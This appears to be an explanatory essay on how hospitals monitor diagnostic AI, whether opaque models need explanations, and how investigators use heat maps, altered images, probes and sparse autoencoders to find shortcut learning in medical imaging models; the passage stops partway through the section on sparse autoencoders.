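Many hospitals use systems that they have not tested on their own patients. In a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, about 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models said they had checked accuracy on local data, and 44% said they had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to do so. The survey did not measure how good the checks were, so a hospital could answer yes whether it had compared 50 scans with the radiologists' reports or run a silent trial for six months.

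Staff often cannot tell whether a system has made mistakes. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety or risk, and asked whether they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Of these, 31% had, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. In 9% of cases, respondents reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision. The survey is small and covers note-taking software as well as diagnostic tools, so it cannot give an error rate. But if a third of the people in charge of safety do not know whether they have seen an error, hospitals' reports will miss many errors.

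Professional bodies want hospitals to check AI products more systematically. The American College of Radiology (ACR) advises them to test each product locally before accepting it and to monitor it continuously afterwards. In the MHRA's announcement, the president of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the Commission's support for monitoring devices while they are in use, saying it would give doctors confidence in the tools.

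Hospitals also need to decide who can act on a bad result before they introduce a system, as ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference in November 2026. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding a single output, suspending the system across a department, and declaring it safe to use again. A radiologist can make the first within seconds. The second may need a manager who can be reached at night, and the third needs evidence that the fault is gone, which may take weeks to collect.

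Suspending the software is harder if it has replaced staff. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. A clinic that had reduced its staff to match would need nearly 80% more readings when it went back to two radiologists per mammogram. If it did not have enough radiologists to do them, it would have to accept delays for every woman or keep using a system it no longer trusted. A hospital could prepare by agreeing which patients would still get two readers during a suspension.

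### Cost and access to data

Makers can reasonably object that they lack the data to monitor accuracy. The hospital holds the biopsy results needed to check the software's output, and privacy law limits what it can share. In several glucose-meter reports that Babic and colleagues examined, the maker had tried to follow up with the user but learned nothing more. The UK Commission proposes putting each side's obligations in the sales contract, partly so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A contract could require the hospital to send the maker confirmed diagnoses, with names removed, every three months, and require the maker to publish what it learns from them.

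Trade bodies in Britain mostly ask for rules in proportion to the risk. In the MHRA's announcement, ABHI, which represents device makers, and the BioIndustry Association both supported the Commission's approach for that reason. As with trials before release, proportionate rules seem fair for software whose output a doctor can easily check. They are less fair where software replaces a human reader, because the harm from not monitoring it then falls on patients who do not know that their diagnosis was missed.

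Whether to publish raw reports is also disputed. Chen lists Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, among the experts who see risks in releasing unvetted reports almost in real time. He warned that "adverse event reporting should not be a crowdsourcing proposition". Most reports are unverified, and a rival or a lawyer could present a large count as proof of danger. Publishing the number of patients each system has scored would reduce that risk more than delaying the reports.

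Small hospitals have less money and fewer cases. If a radiologist needs three minutes per scan, reviewing 500 cleared patients takes 25 hours. In the earlier example, that review would find only about two missed cases, even after a serious decline. A hospital with 30 cases of a disease a year would need about five years to collect the 155 cases required to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

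Pooling results is the most practical answer. Twenty such hospitals would together collect 155 cases in about three months, and one team of statisticians could serve them all. But if sensitivity fell to 80% at only one of the twenty, the pooled figure would drop only from 90% to 89.5%, which would hide the fault. The hospitals would therefore have to record the site, scanner model and software version for each case, so that the team could also compare results among hospitals with the same equipment. Each hospital's main expense would be confirming diagnoses, and the maker could reasonably be expected to pay for that as a condition of selling the system.

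## Whether a system must be understood to be trusted

Monitoring can show that a system is wrong more often than it should be, but it cannot tell a doctor whether the answer on the screen is one of the wrong ones. Many writers on medical AI conclude that hospitals should use a diagnostic system only if its answers come with an explanation. Their argument has three premises:

1. Hospitals should use a diagnostic system only if people can foresee its errors or catch them in time.
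2. A record of accuracy does not make this possible for an opaque system.
3. An explanation does.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend towards either side over time.

Hardly anyone disputes that people should be able to foresee or catch a system's errors, but this requirement needs a limit, since doctors don't catch every mistake in a blood test or a colleague's opinion either. A sensible standard is that people can foresee or catch enough errors for patients to do better with the system than without it.

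Foreseeing errors and catching them also take different knowledge. To foresee errors, a hospital has to know which kinds of patients the system fails on, while catching one requires a doctor to recognise, often within a minute or two, that a particular answer is wrong. Grote (2023) makes a similar distinction in *The Allure of Simplicity*, asking whether each remedy for opacity helps people judge if a model will work elsewhere, and whether it improves the decisions doctors make with the model.

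### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a good enough track record can justify using an opaque system, because medicine already relies on such records. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium steadies patients' moods. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) thinks doctors should generally avoid opaque systems but calls London's argument the best objection to that view.

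London also pointed to explanations that had misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, because in theory this would keep the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Blackman and Veerapen's review includes a similar case, in which drugs given after a heart attack to prevent dangerous heart rhythms increased deaths from those rhythms.

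According to Grote, London wants hospitals to hold AI to the same standard as other medical interventions, preferably by testing it in a randomised trial, and sees no problem with opacity once a system has passed. *Lost in digitalization* (2026) calls this the "proof is in the pudding" argument and lists it as one of two common reasons for thinking that opacity does not matter.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that a process is reliable can come from checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results depend on quirks of the model, a history of successes and failures in use, and expert judgement. If a program for calculating chemotherapy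 doses has this kind of support, staff may trust its doses without following its calculations. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes the view as "externalist" because the justification does not depend on showing what happens inside the algorithm.

Trusting a result does not settle what to do about it. Suppose a reliable program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma point out that both doctors accept the result and put safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this compelling but "still see reasons for fear".

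Durán and Jongsma also note that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though they don't fully understand them. The comparison is limited, because engineers can explain how a scanner forms an image, but nobody can trace how a large network reaches a diagnosis.

A harder problem for reliabilism, which philosophers call the generality problem, is deciding which process has to be reliable. The earlier system that finds 92% of all cancers but 35% of a rare type is a reliable way to detect cancer and an unreliable way to detect that type. A doctor whose patient has the rare type would be relying on the wrong record without knowing it. In practice, a record of accuracy helps people foresee only the errors that somebody has counted separately, and nobody has done that for a hidden subgroup.

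### Drugs carry over between hospitals better than models

Blackman and Veerapen quote another of Grote's objections to the comparison with drugs. Researchers often expect a drug's measured effect to hold outside the trial, but a model can perform much worse at another hospital, even one in the same city. One model for diabetic eye disease surpassed specialists during development, but then could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

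Lithium acts on the body, which works in much the same way in every hospital, but a model works from images and records that also reflect the local scanners, laboratories and habits. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (2026) compared three datasets on 48 measurements that change during an intensive-care stay. Between any two datasets, 18 to 29 of the measurements (37% to 60%) differed significantly in their average, spread, minimum and maximum. The study describes many of these shifts as large, though not every shift reduces accuracy.

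Not every model needs to work at every hospital. *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable*, from Stanford HAI, quotes a researcher who expects models based on biology to work across hospitals, such as a formula that predicts heart disease from physiological measurements. He does not expect this of models that deal with how a hospital runs, because hospitals differ so much in how they admit, test and discharge patients. Many diagnostic systems combine biological and operational data. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, uses both vital signs and doctors' orders.

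Supporters of the drug comparison reply that drugs don't work everywhere either. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, which London co-wrote, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) observe that a drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients, and that clinical research is partly meant to find those limits. They want research to find the limits of models too, and give the example of IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease. The FDA authorised it for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and evidence from those patients does not support using it on anyone else.

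Ratti and Zuchowski (2025), in *Can we test AI like we test drugs?*, think that comparing AI to drugs is useful for suggesting methods but does not prove that drug-trial methods will work unchanged for AI. The main idea they borrow is to record the conditions in which a model has worked, including its data, equipment and users, so that another hospital can check whether it meets them.

Chan doubts that doctors can make this check for an opaque system. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows what went into the decision and can hold back if the patient's age or ethnicity was rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors can compare a patient with a model's training data in the same way. This works for age and ethnicity if the maker publishes them, but it would not have worked for the chest drains in the collapsed-lung images, because nobody had recorded which patients had one.

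The objection that accuracy may not carry over therefore applies mainly to records from other hospitals. A hospital's own record is much better evidence. The silent run in Toronto exposed the file-format fault in about five months, even though nobody could interpret the network. Local testing helps much less with rare groups, which provide too few cases, or with a shortcut that works at every hospital. For those errors, a record of accuracy does not seem to be enough.

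### Explanations that misdescribe the model

A record gives a doctor only limited guidance in a disagreement. Suppose a doctor is right about 85% of patients on some yes-or-no question, the system is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the system is

(0.90 × 0.15) / (0.90 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85) = 61%

A doctor who always deferred to the system would be wrong in 39% of disagreements, and the record would not show which ones. Explanations are supposed to help doctors identify those cases.

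Most explanations of opaque systems are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the system has given its answer. For an image, the explanation is usually a heat map that colours the regions that most influenced the output. For a patient's records, it may be a list of weights. In Grote's example, the method attributes a prediction of kidney failure 25% to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to high creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

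The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of an opaque system must be wrong at least some of the time. If an explanation always matched the system, the hospital could use the explanation instead. Suppose a simple explanatory model gives the same answer as the opaque system for 950 of 1,000 patients, and the opaque system is wrong about 80 of the 1,000. The 50 mismatches could all be among those 80, because the system's answers for unusual patients are hard for a simple model to imitate. The explanation would then match the system on only 30 of its 80 errors.

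Durán and Jongsma reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. A doctor who sees a heat map has no independent reason to think it shows what the network did, because the method that produced the map may be as hard to check as the network. Grote cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which some popular methods often produced much the same map for a trained network and for one that had learned nothing.

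Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanations are inadequate for doctors making decisions about a single patient. Even an accurate account of how a model reached its answer does not show that the answer is right. Grote says that heat maps show doctors where to look but not what to see. If a map highlights the lower left lung, the network may have responded to a patch of infection, the edge of the heart or a wire across the chest. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume it was the infection.

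*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that post hoc explanations are approximate but argues that critics ask too much of them. Scientists learn from simplified models that are false in detail. Human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and others still rely on those reasons. In one experiment the paper cites, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

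This is a good defence of using explanations to learn how a system usually behaves. It is a weaker defence of the claim that explanations let people catch errors, because a simplification that holds for typical patients may fail for unusual ones, whom a model is also most likely to get wrong.

### Interpretable models and the price in accuracy

Rudin proposes building interpretable models for high-stakes settings instead of explaining opaque ones. Interpretable models are simple enough for a person to follow how each input changes the output. The explanation cannot misdescribe the model because the model itself is the explanation.

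The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. In a hospital that sees 500 cancers a year, an interpretable system with a sensitivity of 90% would miss ten more of them than an opaque system with 92%. London considers such a loss hard to justify, since the patients bear it.

Rudin denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. With noisy data, many different models can usually reach almost the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Some opaque models also owe part of their lead to overfitting, and that part disappears on new patients. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) cites a model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as the scores doctors already used.

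Blackman and Veerapen reply that, mathematically, interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model can equal the best model overall but never beat it. This is correct but of little help to a hospital, which must choose among products that developers built from limited data rather than among all possible models. With limited data, a restriction that stops a developer from fitting noise can improve the result. The argument also leaves the size of any loss unknown, and it could be zero.

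The answer probably depends on the kind of data. Blood results and medical histories already mean something to a doctor, so a short formula can do well with them. The individual pixels of an image mean nothing, and a model has to combine thousands of them to get anything a radiologist would recognise. About three-quarters of the devices on the FDA's list are in radiology, so good results with simple scores do not carry over to most authorised products.

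A small loss of accuracy can also be worth accepting if someone reads the interpretable model and uses what they learn to repair it. In the example, suppose that one cancer in 20 belongs to a type that the interpretable system finds only 35% of the time, and that a doctor who reads the model sees why. If a repair raises the figure to 90%, the system will find about 14 more cancers a year, which more than makes up for the ten fewer it found than the opaque system. If nobody reads the model, those ten cancers are missed without any benefit to patients in return.

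Yoon and two co-authors (2021) argue that interpretability should have primacy "alongside empiricism". This seems right at least in that a readable model still needs testing, since a clear formula can be wrong.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The best-known case for readable models comes from Caruana and colleagues (2015), who predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. Their model was additive. It gives each input its own term and adds the terms up:

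log-odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(blood pressure) + …

The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The terms can be curves, so the model is more flexible than one that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, and a person can still plot and inspect each one. The full model also has terms for some pairs of inputs. The asthma term was negative, so the model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for similar patients without it.

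Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent patients with both straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment more than made up for the extra danger. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die on an ordinary ward but only 5% die in intensive care, and that 10% of those without asthma die on an ordinary ward. The records will show death rates of 5% with asthma and 10% without, and an additive model fitted to them will have an asthma term of about −0.75.

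The prediction is accurate as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients the same way. But if a hospital used the score to decide who could safely stay out of intensive care, it would move asthma patients to the ward, and up to 100 more in every 1,000 of them would die.

Internal and external validation would probably both have missed the model's error about asthma, because other hospitals also treat asthma patients aggressively. A randomised trial of the score might have revealed the danger, but only through patients' deaths. Someone who knew about asthma could spot the error by reading one term of the model. Researchers had seen the same pattern years earlier in a set of rules learned from the data, and had decided against using a more accurate neural network because they could not tell what else it had learned.

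London reads the case differently, in a reply that Blackman and Veerapen quote. The model is right about asthma if the aim is to predict who will die under standard care. It goes wrong only when a hospital uses it to decide who needs intensive care. With better records of each patient's treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London therefore concludes that hospitals should use a model only for the task on which researchers have tested it.

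He is right about the cause, which is similar to using cost as a stand-in for illness. But somebody has to notice that the task and the data do not match, and in this case the readable model made the mismatch obvious. A hospital that bought an opaque score for "pneumonia risk" might easily have assumed that it measured the need for care.

The method has limits. It worked because asthma was a named input and doctors had a firm opinion about it. They would have no such opinion about most terms in a model with 200 inputs. Grote cites research in which people struggled to spot faults even in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in. London also warns that people may mistake an association they can read in a model for a cause. For example, a less experienced reader might have concluded that asthma protects the lungs.

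A developer can repair the fault by raising the asthma term by hand, but deleting the term may not help, because the model could learn the same pattern from inhaler prescriptions.

### What explanations do to doctors' decisions

Researchers can test whether explanations help doctors catch an AI system's errors by including wrong AI answers in a reader study and comparing how often doctors accept them with and without explanations. The tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it is called automation bias.

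Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which advice from a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, which did not significantly reduce this loss. The explanations may still have had a small benefit, but the result is evidence against the idea that explanations make an opaque system safe, because the AI's errors were systematic.

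In a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, which Hatherley and colleagues emphasize, radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when given heat maps with the AI's answers than with the answers alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

The two results are compatible. Finding a lesion is partly a search, and a heat map shows the radiologist where to look. If nothing is there, the mistake is easy to see. But a biased system may highlight a reasonable part of the image and draw the wrong conclusion from it, and the map makes that conclusion look better supported than it is. This is only a possible explanation, since the studies also differed in tasks and participants.

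Other experiments have also had mixed results. Hatherley and colleagues cite one in which explanations reduced over-reliance and another in which they sometimes increased it. In a third, people reported about as much trust in a system when its explanations contained no information as when they were real. Trust is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation works. Blackman and Veerapen cite a 2024 study in which radiologists struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones.

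That finding also weakens Blackman and Veerapen's own conclusion. They reject opaque systems that act alone but accept them where a doctor makes the final decision. But a doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad adds little protection, which was the original worry behind the argument for explanations.

Some evidence of over-reliance also comes from ordinary care. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report on 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model, which can write out reasons for its advice. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Some clinicians might have made the same mistakes without the software, so it may not have caused all 67.

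Clinicians do not always want explanations. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues cite interviews in which users of a clinical model often felt no need to know how it reached its predictions, but also held mistaken beliefs about what it could do. A short description of which patients the model fails on might have helped them more than an explanation of each prediction.

Changing how doctors receive the advice may also work better than explaining it. Hatherley and colleagues describe "cognitive forcing", in which the software makes doctors record their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before it shows its answer. A doctor who saw 100 cases a day would spend 50 minutes waiting, so a hospital might reserve the delay for cases where mistakes do the most harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin mention another proposal, in which the system withholds some of its recommendations.

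The evidence is still limited. In 2023, Grote knew of no study that had tested explanations on medical professionals in realistic clinical conditions. Reviews from 2025 and 2026 do little to change that assessment, and the experiments that Hatherley and colleagues rely on in their 2026 defence all date from 2024 or earlier. Most of this research uses written cases or stored images, so doctors have more time than usual and no patient is at risk. The general claim that explanations let people catch errors looks false. Some explanations help with some errors, and a hospital can find out which only by including wrong AI answers in its tests.

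### Two equally accurate systems

Suppose a hospital can buy either of two systems that answer the same yes-or-no question. Both are right about the same 900 of every 1,000 patients. System A gives only its answer, and system B adds an explanation. B seems the obvious choice, since the hospital gets the same answers and something extra.

But the decision that affects patients is the one the doctor makes after seeing the system's answer. The table gives invented figures for how often doctors overrule each system. Overruling a wrong answer corrects it, and overruling a right one creates an error.

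| | System A | System B, if its explanations reveal mistakes | System B, if its explanations only reassure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overruled, of 100 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| Right answers overruled, of 900 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Final errors | 70 + 20 = 90 | 50 + 15 = 65 | 85 + 10 = 95 |

B prevents 25 errors per 1,000 patients if its explanations reveal mistakes, but causes five more than A if they only reassure, even though doctors would probably say they trusted B more. Accuracy figures for the software would not distinguish these cases, but a reader study could if it included enough wrong answers, some of them systematic.

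The hospital might still buy B even if its explanations didn't help doctors. It could switch them off on the ward and give them to the people who investigate faults, who have time to compare hundreds of explanations and look for a pattern such as the chest drains. This would be worthwhile only if the explanations accurately reflected how the model worked. Merely plausible explanations would mislead the investigators too, and the hospital would do better to choose whichever system had the stronger record on patients like its own.

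## Inspecting the model to find its errors

An explanation of one answer can help a doctor diagnose a patient, but an investigator needs to know how the model behaves across many cases. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI system that gave detailed explanations than with one that gave none. But a hospital can't learn from this result whether the system scores every lesion differently under warm lighting. To find out, an investigator has to run many images through the model, alter some of them, or compare the model with others.

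Which methods a hospital can use depends partly on its access to the model. Some methods need only the model's outputs, so a hospital can use them on a commercial product. Others need the model's weights or internal activity (the numbers it computes between the image and the answer), which makers rarely release.

### Heat maps

Many heat maps start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used a version called Expected Gradients. It defines the importance of pixel *i* in image *x* as the average of

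(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × (gradient of the output at pixel *i*, computed on a blend of *x* and *x*′)

where *x*′ is a reference image, in this case an X-ray of someone without COVID-19. The computer picks a reference, blends it with the patient's image in a random proportion, computes the product and repeats this with many other references. Gradients require the weights. A simpler method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output moves, so it also works on a closed product.

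The team had trained networks on the same kind of data that several published COVID-19 detectors used. The positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific papers and the negative ones from the NIH, so the networks could use any difference between the two sources as a shortcut. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, the image edges and the diaphragm.

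Some developers of the published detectors had also drawn heat maps but noticed no shortcuts. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, points out that these developers reported only one to three maps each. If a shortcut shows up clearly on 20% of maps, there is a 51% chance that none of three maps will clearly show it, but only about a 0.1% chance that none of 30 will. Reviewing enough maps properly takes a lot of expert time.

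A heat map may also reflect the image more than the model, since some popular methods produce much the same map for an untrained network. Researchers check for this by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a map that barely changes is capturing patterns in the data, such as edges. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map that does change can still be misleading.

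Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, replace the reading of individual maps with a statistical comparison across models, which they call OSCAR. Suppose an investigator suspects that a detector of fluid around the lungs relies on the patient's sex. The method needs two more networks, one trained to detect fluid on data in which sex and fluid are unrelated, and one trained to recognise sex. The investigator then:

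1. draws a heat map from all three networks for every test image;
2. divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by average heat;
3. takes each region's median rank across the images, which gives one ranking per network;
4. measures how closely the suspect network's ranking follows the sex network's, after removing whatever the balanced network's ranking explains.

The last step is a partial correlation. The investigator fits one line for each of the two rankings, predicting it from the balanced network's ranking, and then correlates the two sets of residuals.

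Achara and colleagues tested this on a network they had deliberately biased. Of its 10,000 training X-rays, 9,950 showed either a woman with fluid or a man without it. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and the choice of regions. It fell towards zero as the researchers added exceptions to the training data. The partial correlation was 0.89 on brain scans, where the diagnosis was Alzheimer's disease and the shortcut was sex.

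OSCAR can only test for a feature that someone already suspects, and it needs training images labelled with that feature and access to the model's weights. A high correlation shows only that two networks respond to the same places in an image. One might respond to fluid at the base of the lungs and the other to breast tissue in front of it. The balanced network is meant to remove that kind of overlap, but Achara and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned shortcuts of its own.

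### Altered images

Investigators can get more direct evidence by changing one thing in an image and seeing whether the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the patches containing the side markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. In the negative image, the log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85. The raw outputs they report show that the odds went from about one in a million to roughly even. In the positive image, the log-odds fell by 5.63, but the network still put the probability of COVID-19 at about 99%.

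Any foreign patch might disturb a network, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and calculated

*p* = (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of random swaps and *r* the number that had a larger effect than the marker. No random patch had a larger effect in the positive image (*p* = 1/1,001, or 0.001), and four did in the negative image (*p* = 5/1,001, or 0.005). The team later repeated the experiment on a random sample of X-rays and got the same result.

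Finding this shortcut was not enough to repair the networks. On held-out images from their own sources, they had AUROCs above 0.99, compared with 0.70 to 0.76 on outside data. The team cropped the X-rays to the central 75%, which removed the markers, and retrained the networks, but the outside results did not improve. The networks had probably switched to other differences between the sources. Training on positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals and period helped more, raising the outside AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80 with about a twentieth as many images.

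Editing images by hand needs only the model's output, but it tests only the changes the investigator has thought of. Generative networks, which create images, can suggest others. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues studied five classifiers of skin lesions, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained generators that turn a photograph into two near copies, one that the classifier scores as benign and one as malignant. The training discourages changes that do not affect the score. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these images in pairs, without knowing which was which, and described the differences in their own words.

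For all five classifiers, the most common difference between the paired images was that one lesion was darker. Dermatologists also treat dark pigment as a warning sign, and the classifiers mostly used it the same way. But the dermatologists also noted differences in the surrounding skin, such as hair, texture and colour. For one classifier, 42% of pairs had one image with a pinker background than the other.

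To confirm that colour mattered, the team digitally shifted the tint of 20,260 images. Making images pinker lowered the malignancy scores from a classifier called DeepDerm by up to 0.17 and raised those from an app called Scanoma, so a change in lighting could move the two scores in opposite directions. For ordinary photographs, the generated versions that the classifiers scored as malignant also tended to have darker background skin. The study could not determine whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or lighting, because the generators can change both together.

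This method needs the complete model, and the developers of several other classifiers refused to share theirs. It also relies on dermatologists to see and describe the differences, and a classifier might use a pattern too faint for them to see or describe. How often they notice a difference doesn't reliably show how much it affects the score, because a subtle change can have a large effect and go unnoticed.

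RoentMod edits a real chest X-ray to show a disease described in a text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass". It adds noise to the X-ray, then uses a generator trained on chest X-rays to remove the noise in a way that fits the prompt. Two readers assessed 800 altered images and judged 93% of them realistic, although the study included no real X-rays for comparison. For six of the eight diseases tried, the requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of images. Cooke and colleagues dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, after success rates of 76% and 70%.

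They then added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and ran the edited images through four publicly available models. In all four, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. Even in Ark+, the model least affected, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to respond partly to a general impression of sickness, which would make them less useful for telling one disease from another.

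Part of the effect comes from the generator. An unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most diseases, and in 92% of those for fluid in the lungs. A model that reported an enlarged heart in those images was correct. This probably does not explain the whole result, because Cooke and colleagues reported the median change. If fewer than half of the images gain an enlarged heart, the median change in a perfect model's heart score should stay near zero. But the generator may also leave traces that models can detect but readers can't see.

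Adding the altered images to the training data also improved the model's AUROC on outside data for five of six diseases, by 1% to 11%. The new model had a smaller fault in the opposite direction, tending to underestimate one disease when another was present, because only one disease had been added to each altered image.

### Adding a side marker to 200 normal X-rays

Suppose a hospital suspects that its pneumonia detector responds to the side marker of a hospital that supplied training data. An investigator collects 200 normal X-rays, removes any markers, and makes two altered copies of each. One copy has the suspect marker in its usual corner. The other has a plain letter of the same size in the same place, as a control. The investigator runs all 600 images through the detector at its normal threshold. With invented figures, the results might be:

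| | No marker | Plain letter | Suspect marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 200 | 10 | 12 | 58 |
| Newly flagged, of the 190 not flagged before | – | 4 | 49 |
| Average change in log-odds | – | +0.1 | +1.8 |

The marker turned 49 of 190 negative results positive (26%, 95% confidence interval 20% to 32%), while the plain letter turned 2%. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) call this share the spurious score in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their experiments, they counted a model as relying on a signal if its score was above 85% and as free of it if the score was below 10%. This detector's score falls between the two, so it uses the marker along with other evidence. A rise of 1.8 in log-odds would take a patient's risk of pneumonia from 10% to 40%.

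The test is sensitive because it compares each X-ray with itself, so differences between patients cancel out. It also finds a fault that the AUROC could miss. If every X-ray at a hospital carried the marker and all the log-odds rose by 1.8, the AUROC would not change, but specificity would fall from 95% to 71%.

To look for missed cases, the investigator would erase the marker from X-rays of patients who have pneumonia and count how many scores drop below the threshold.

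A negative result supports only a narrow conclusion. If none of the 190 results had changed, the true share of results that change could still have been as high as about 1.6%, and the detector could still have been using a different marker, or the same marker in another corner.

### Probes

A probe is a simple model that predicts a feature of the input from a network's internal activity. To find out whether a network detects chest drains, an investigator runs labelled X-rays through it, saves the numbers from one layer, and fits a logistic regression that predicts from those numbers whether a drain is present. If the probe predicts accurately on new X-rays, that layer contains information about drains. The investigator needs labels for the feature and access to the network's internal activity.

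In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and the text of medical reports. They attached 17 probes at successive depths of its image network and had each probe predict the disease. They then compared how confident the probes were for patients with and without a drain, measuring confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5.

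The model's confidence that a patient had a collapsed lung stayed low and similar in all groups through the first 13 blocks of layers, then diverged. Among patients without a collapsed lung, it ended up higher for those with a drain. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, small, localised ones, such as a red square, affected the later layers, while noise spread across the image affected the early ones. The drain results fit that pattern, but real signs of disease may also emerge late, so the timing is only weak evidence of a shortcut.

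The final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a much larger gap in another network, with scores of 0.94 and 0.77. The two comparisons may not be equivalent. Pedersen and colleagues probably calculated each figure within its own group. If so, everyone in the first group had a drain, so drains could not help the probe separate the sick from the healthy.

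The labels were also unreliable. Software had labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung, and it marked a drain in 46% of those test images, which seems high. The researchers checked five images labelled as having no drain and found a drain in three. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the finding weakens any conclusion that depends on comparing the two groups.

Even a probe that works perfectly doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Suppose a network's last layer holds two numbers, *a* for cloudiness in the lungs and *b* for the shadow of breast tissue, and the output is

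score = 3*a* + 0*b*

A probe can predict the patient's sex from *b*, but changing *b* has no effect on the score. Networks can contain such unused information because their early layers learn many general patterns, and training does not necessarily remove the irrelevant ones.

Achara and colleagues tested how well a probe could predict sex from networks trained on lopsided or balanced data. In one type of network, the probe's AUROC was 0.92 with lopsided training data and 0.91 with balanced data, even though the balanced network did much better on the groups that the lopsided one failed. In a second type, the AUROC was 0.88 with lopsided data and 0.76 with balanced data, so the amount of readable information sometimes does fall when a shortcut loses its value. It is still a poor measure of whether a model uses a feature. To show that, an investigator has to change the feature, in the image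 or in the model's internal activity, and measure the output.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only features that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks internal activity into features without being told what to look for. It rewrites the list of numbers *h* for each image as a sum of patterns:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, which is the feature, and each *z* is how strongly that feature is active in the image. A common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

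(error in rebuilding *h*)² + λ × (|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + |*z*₃| + …)

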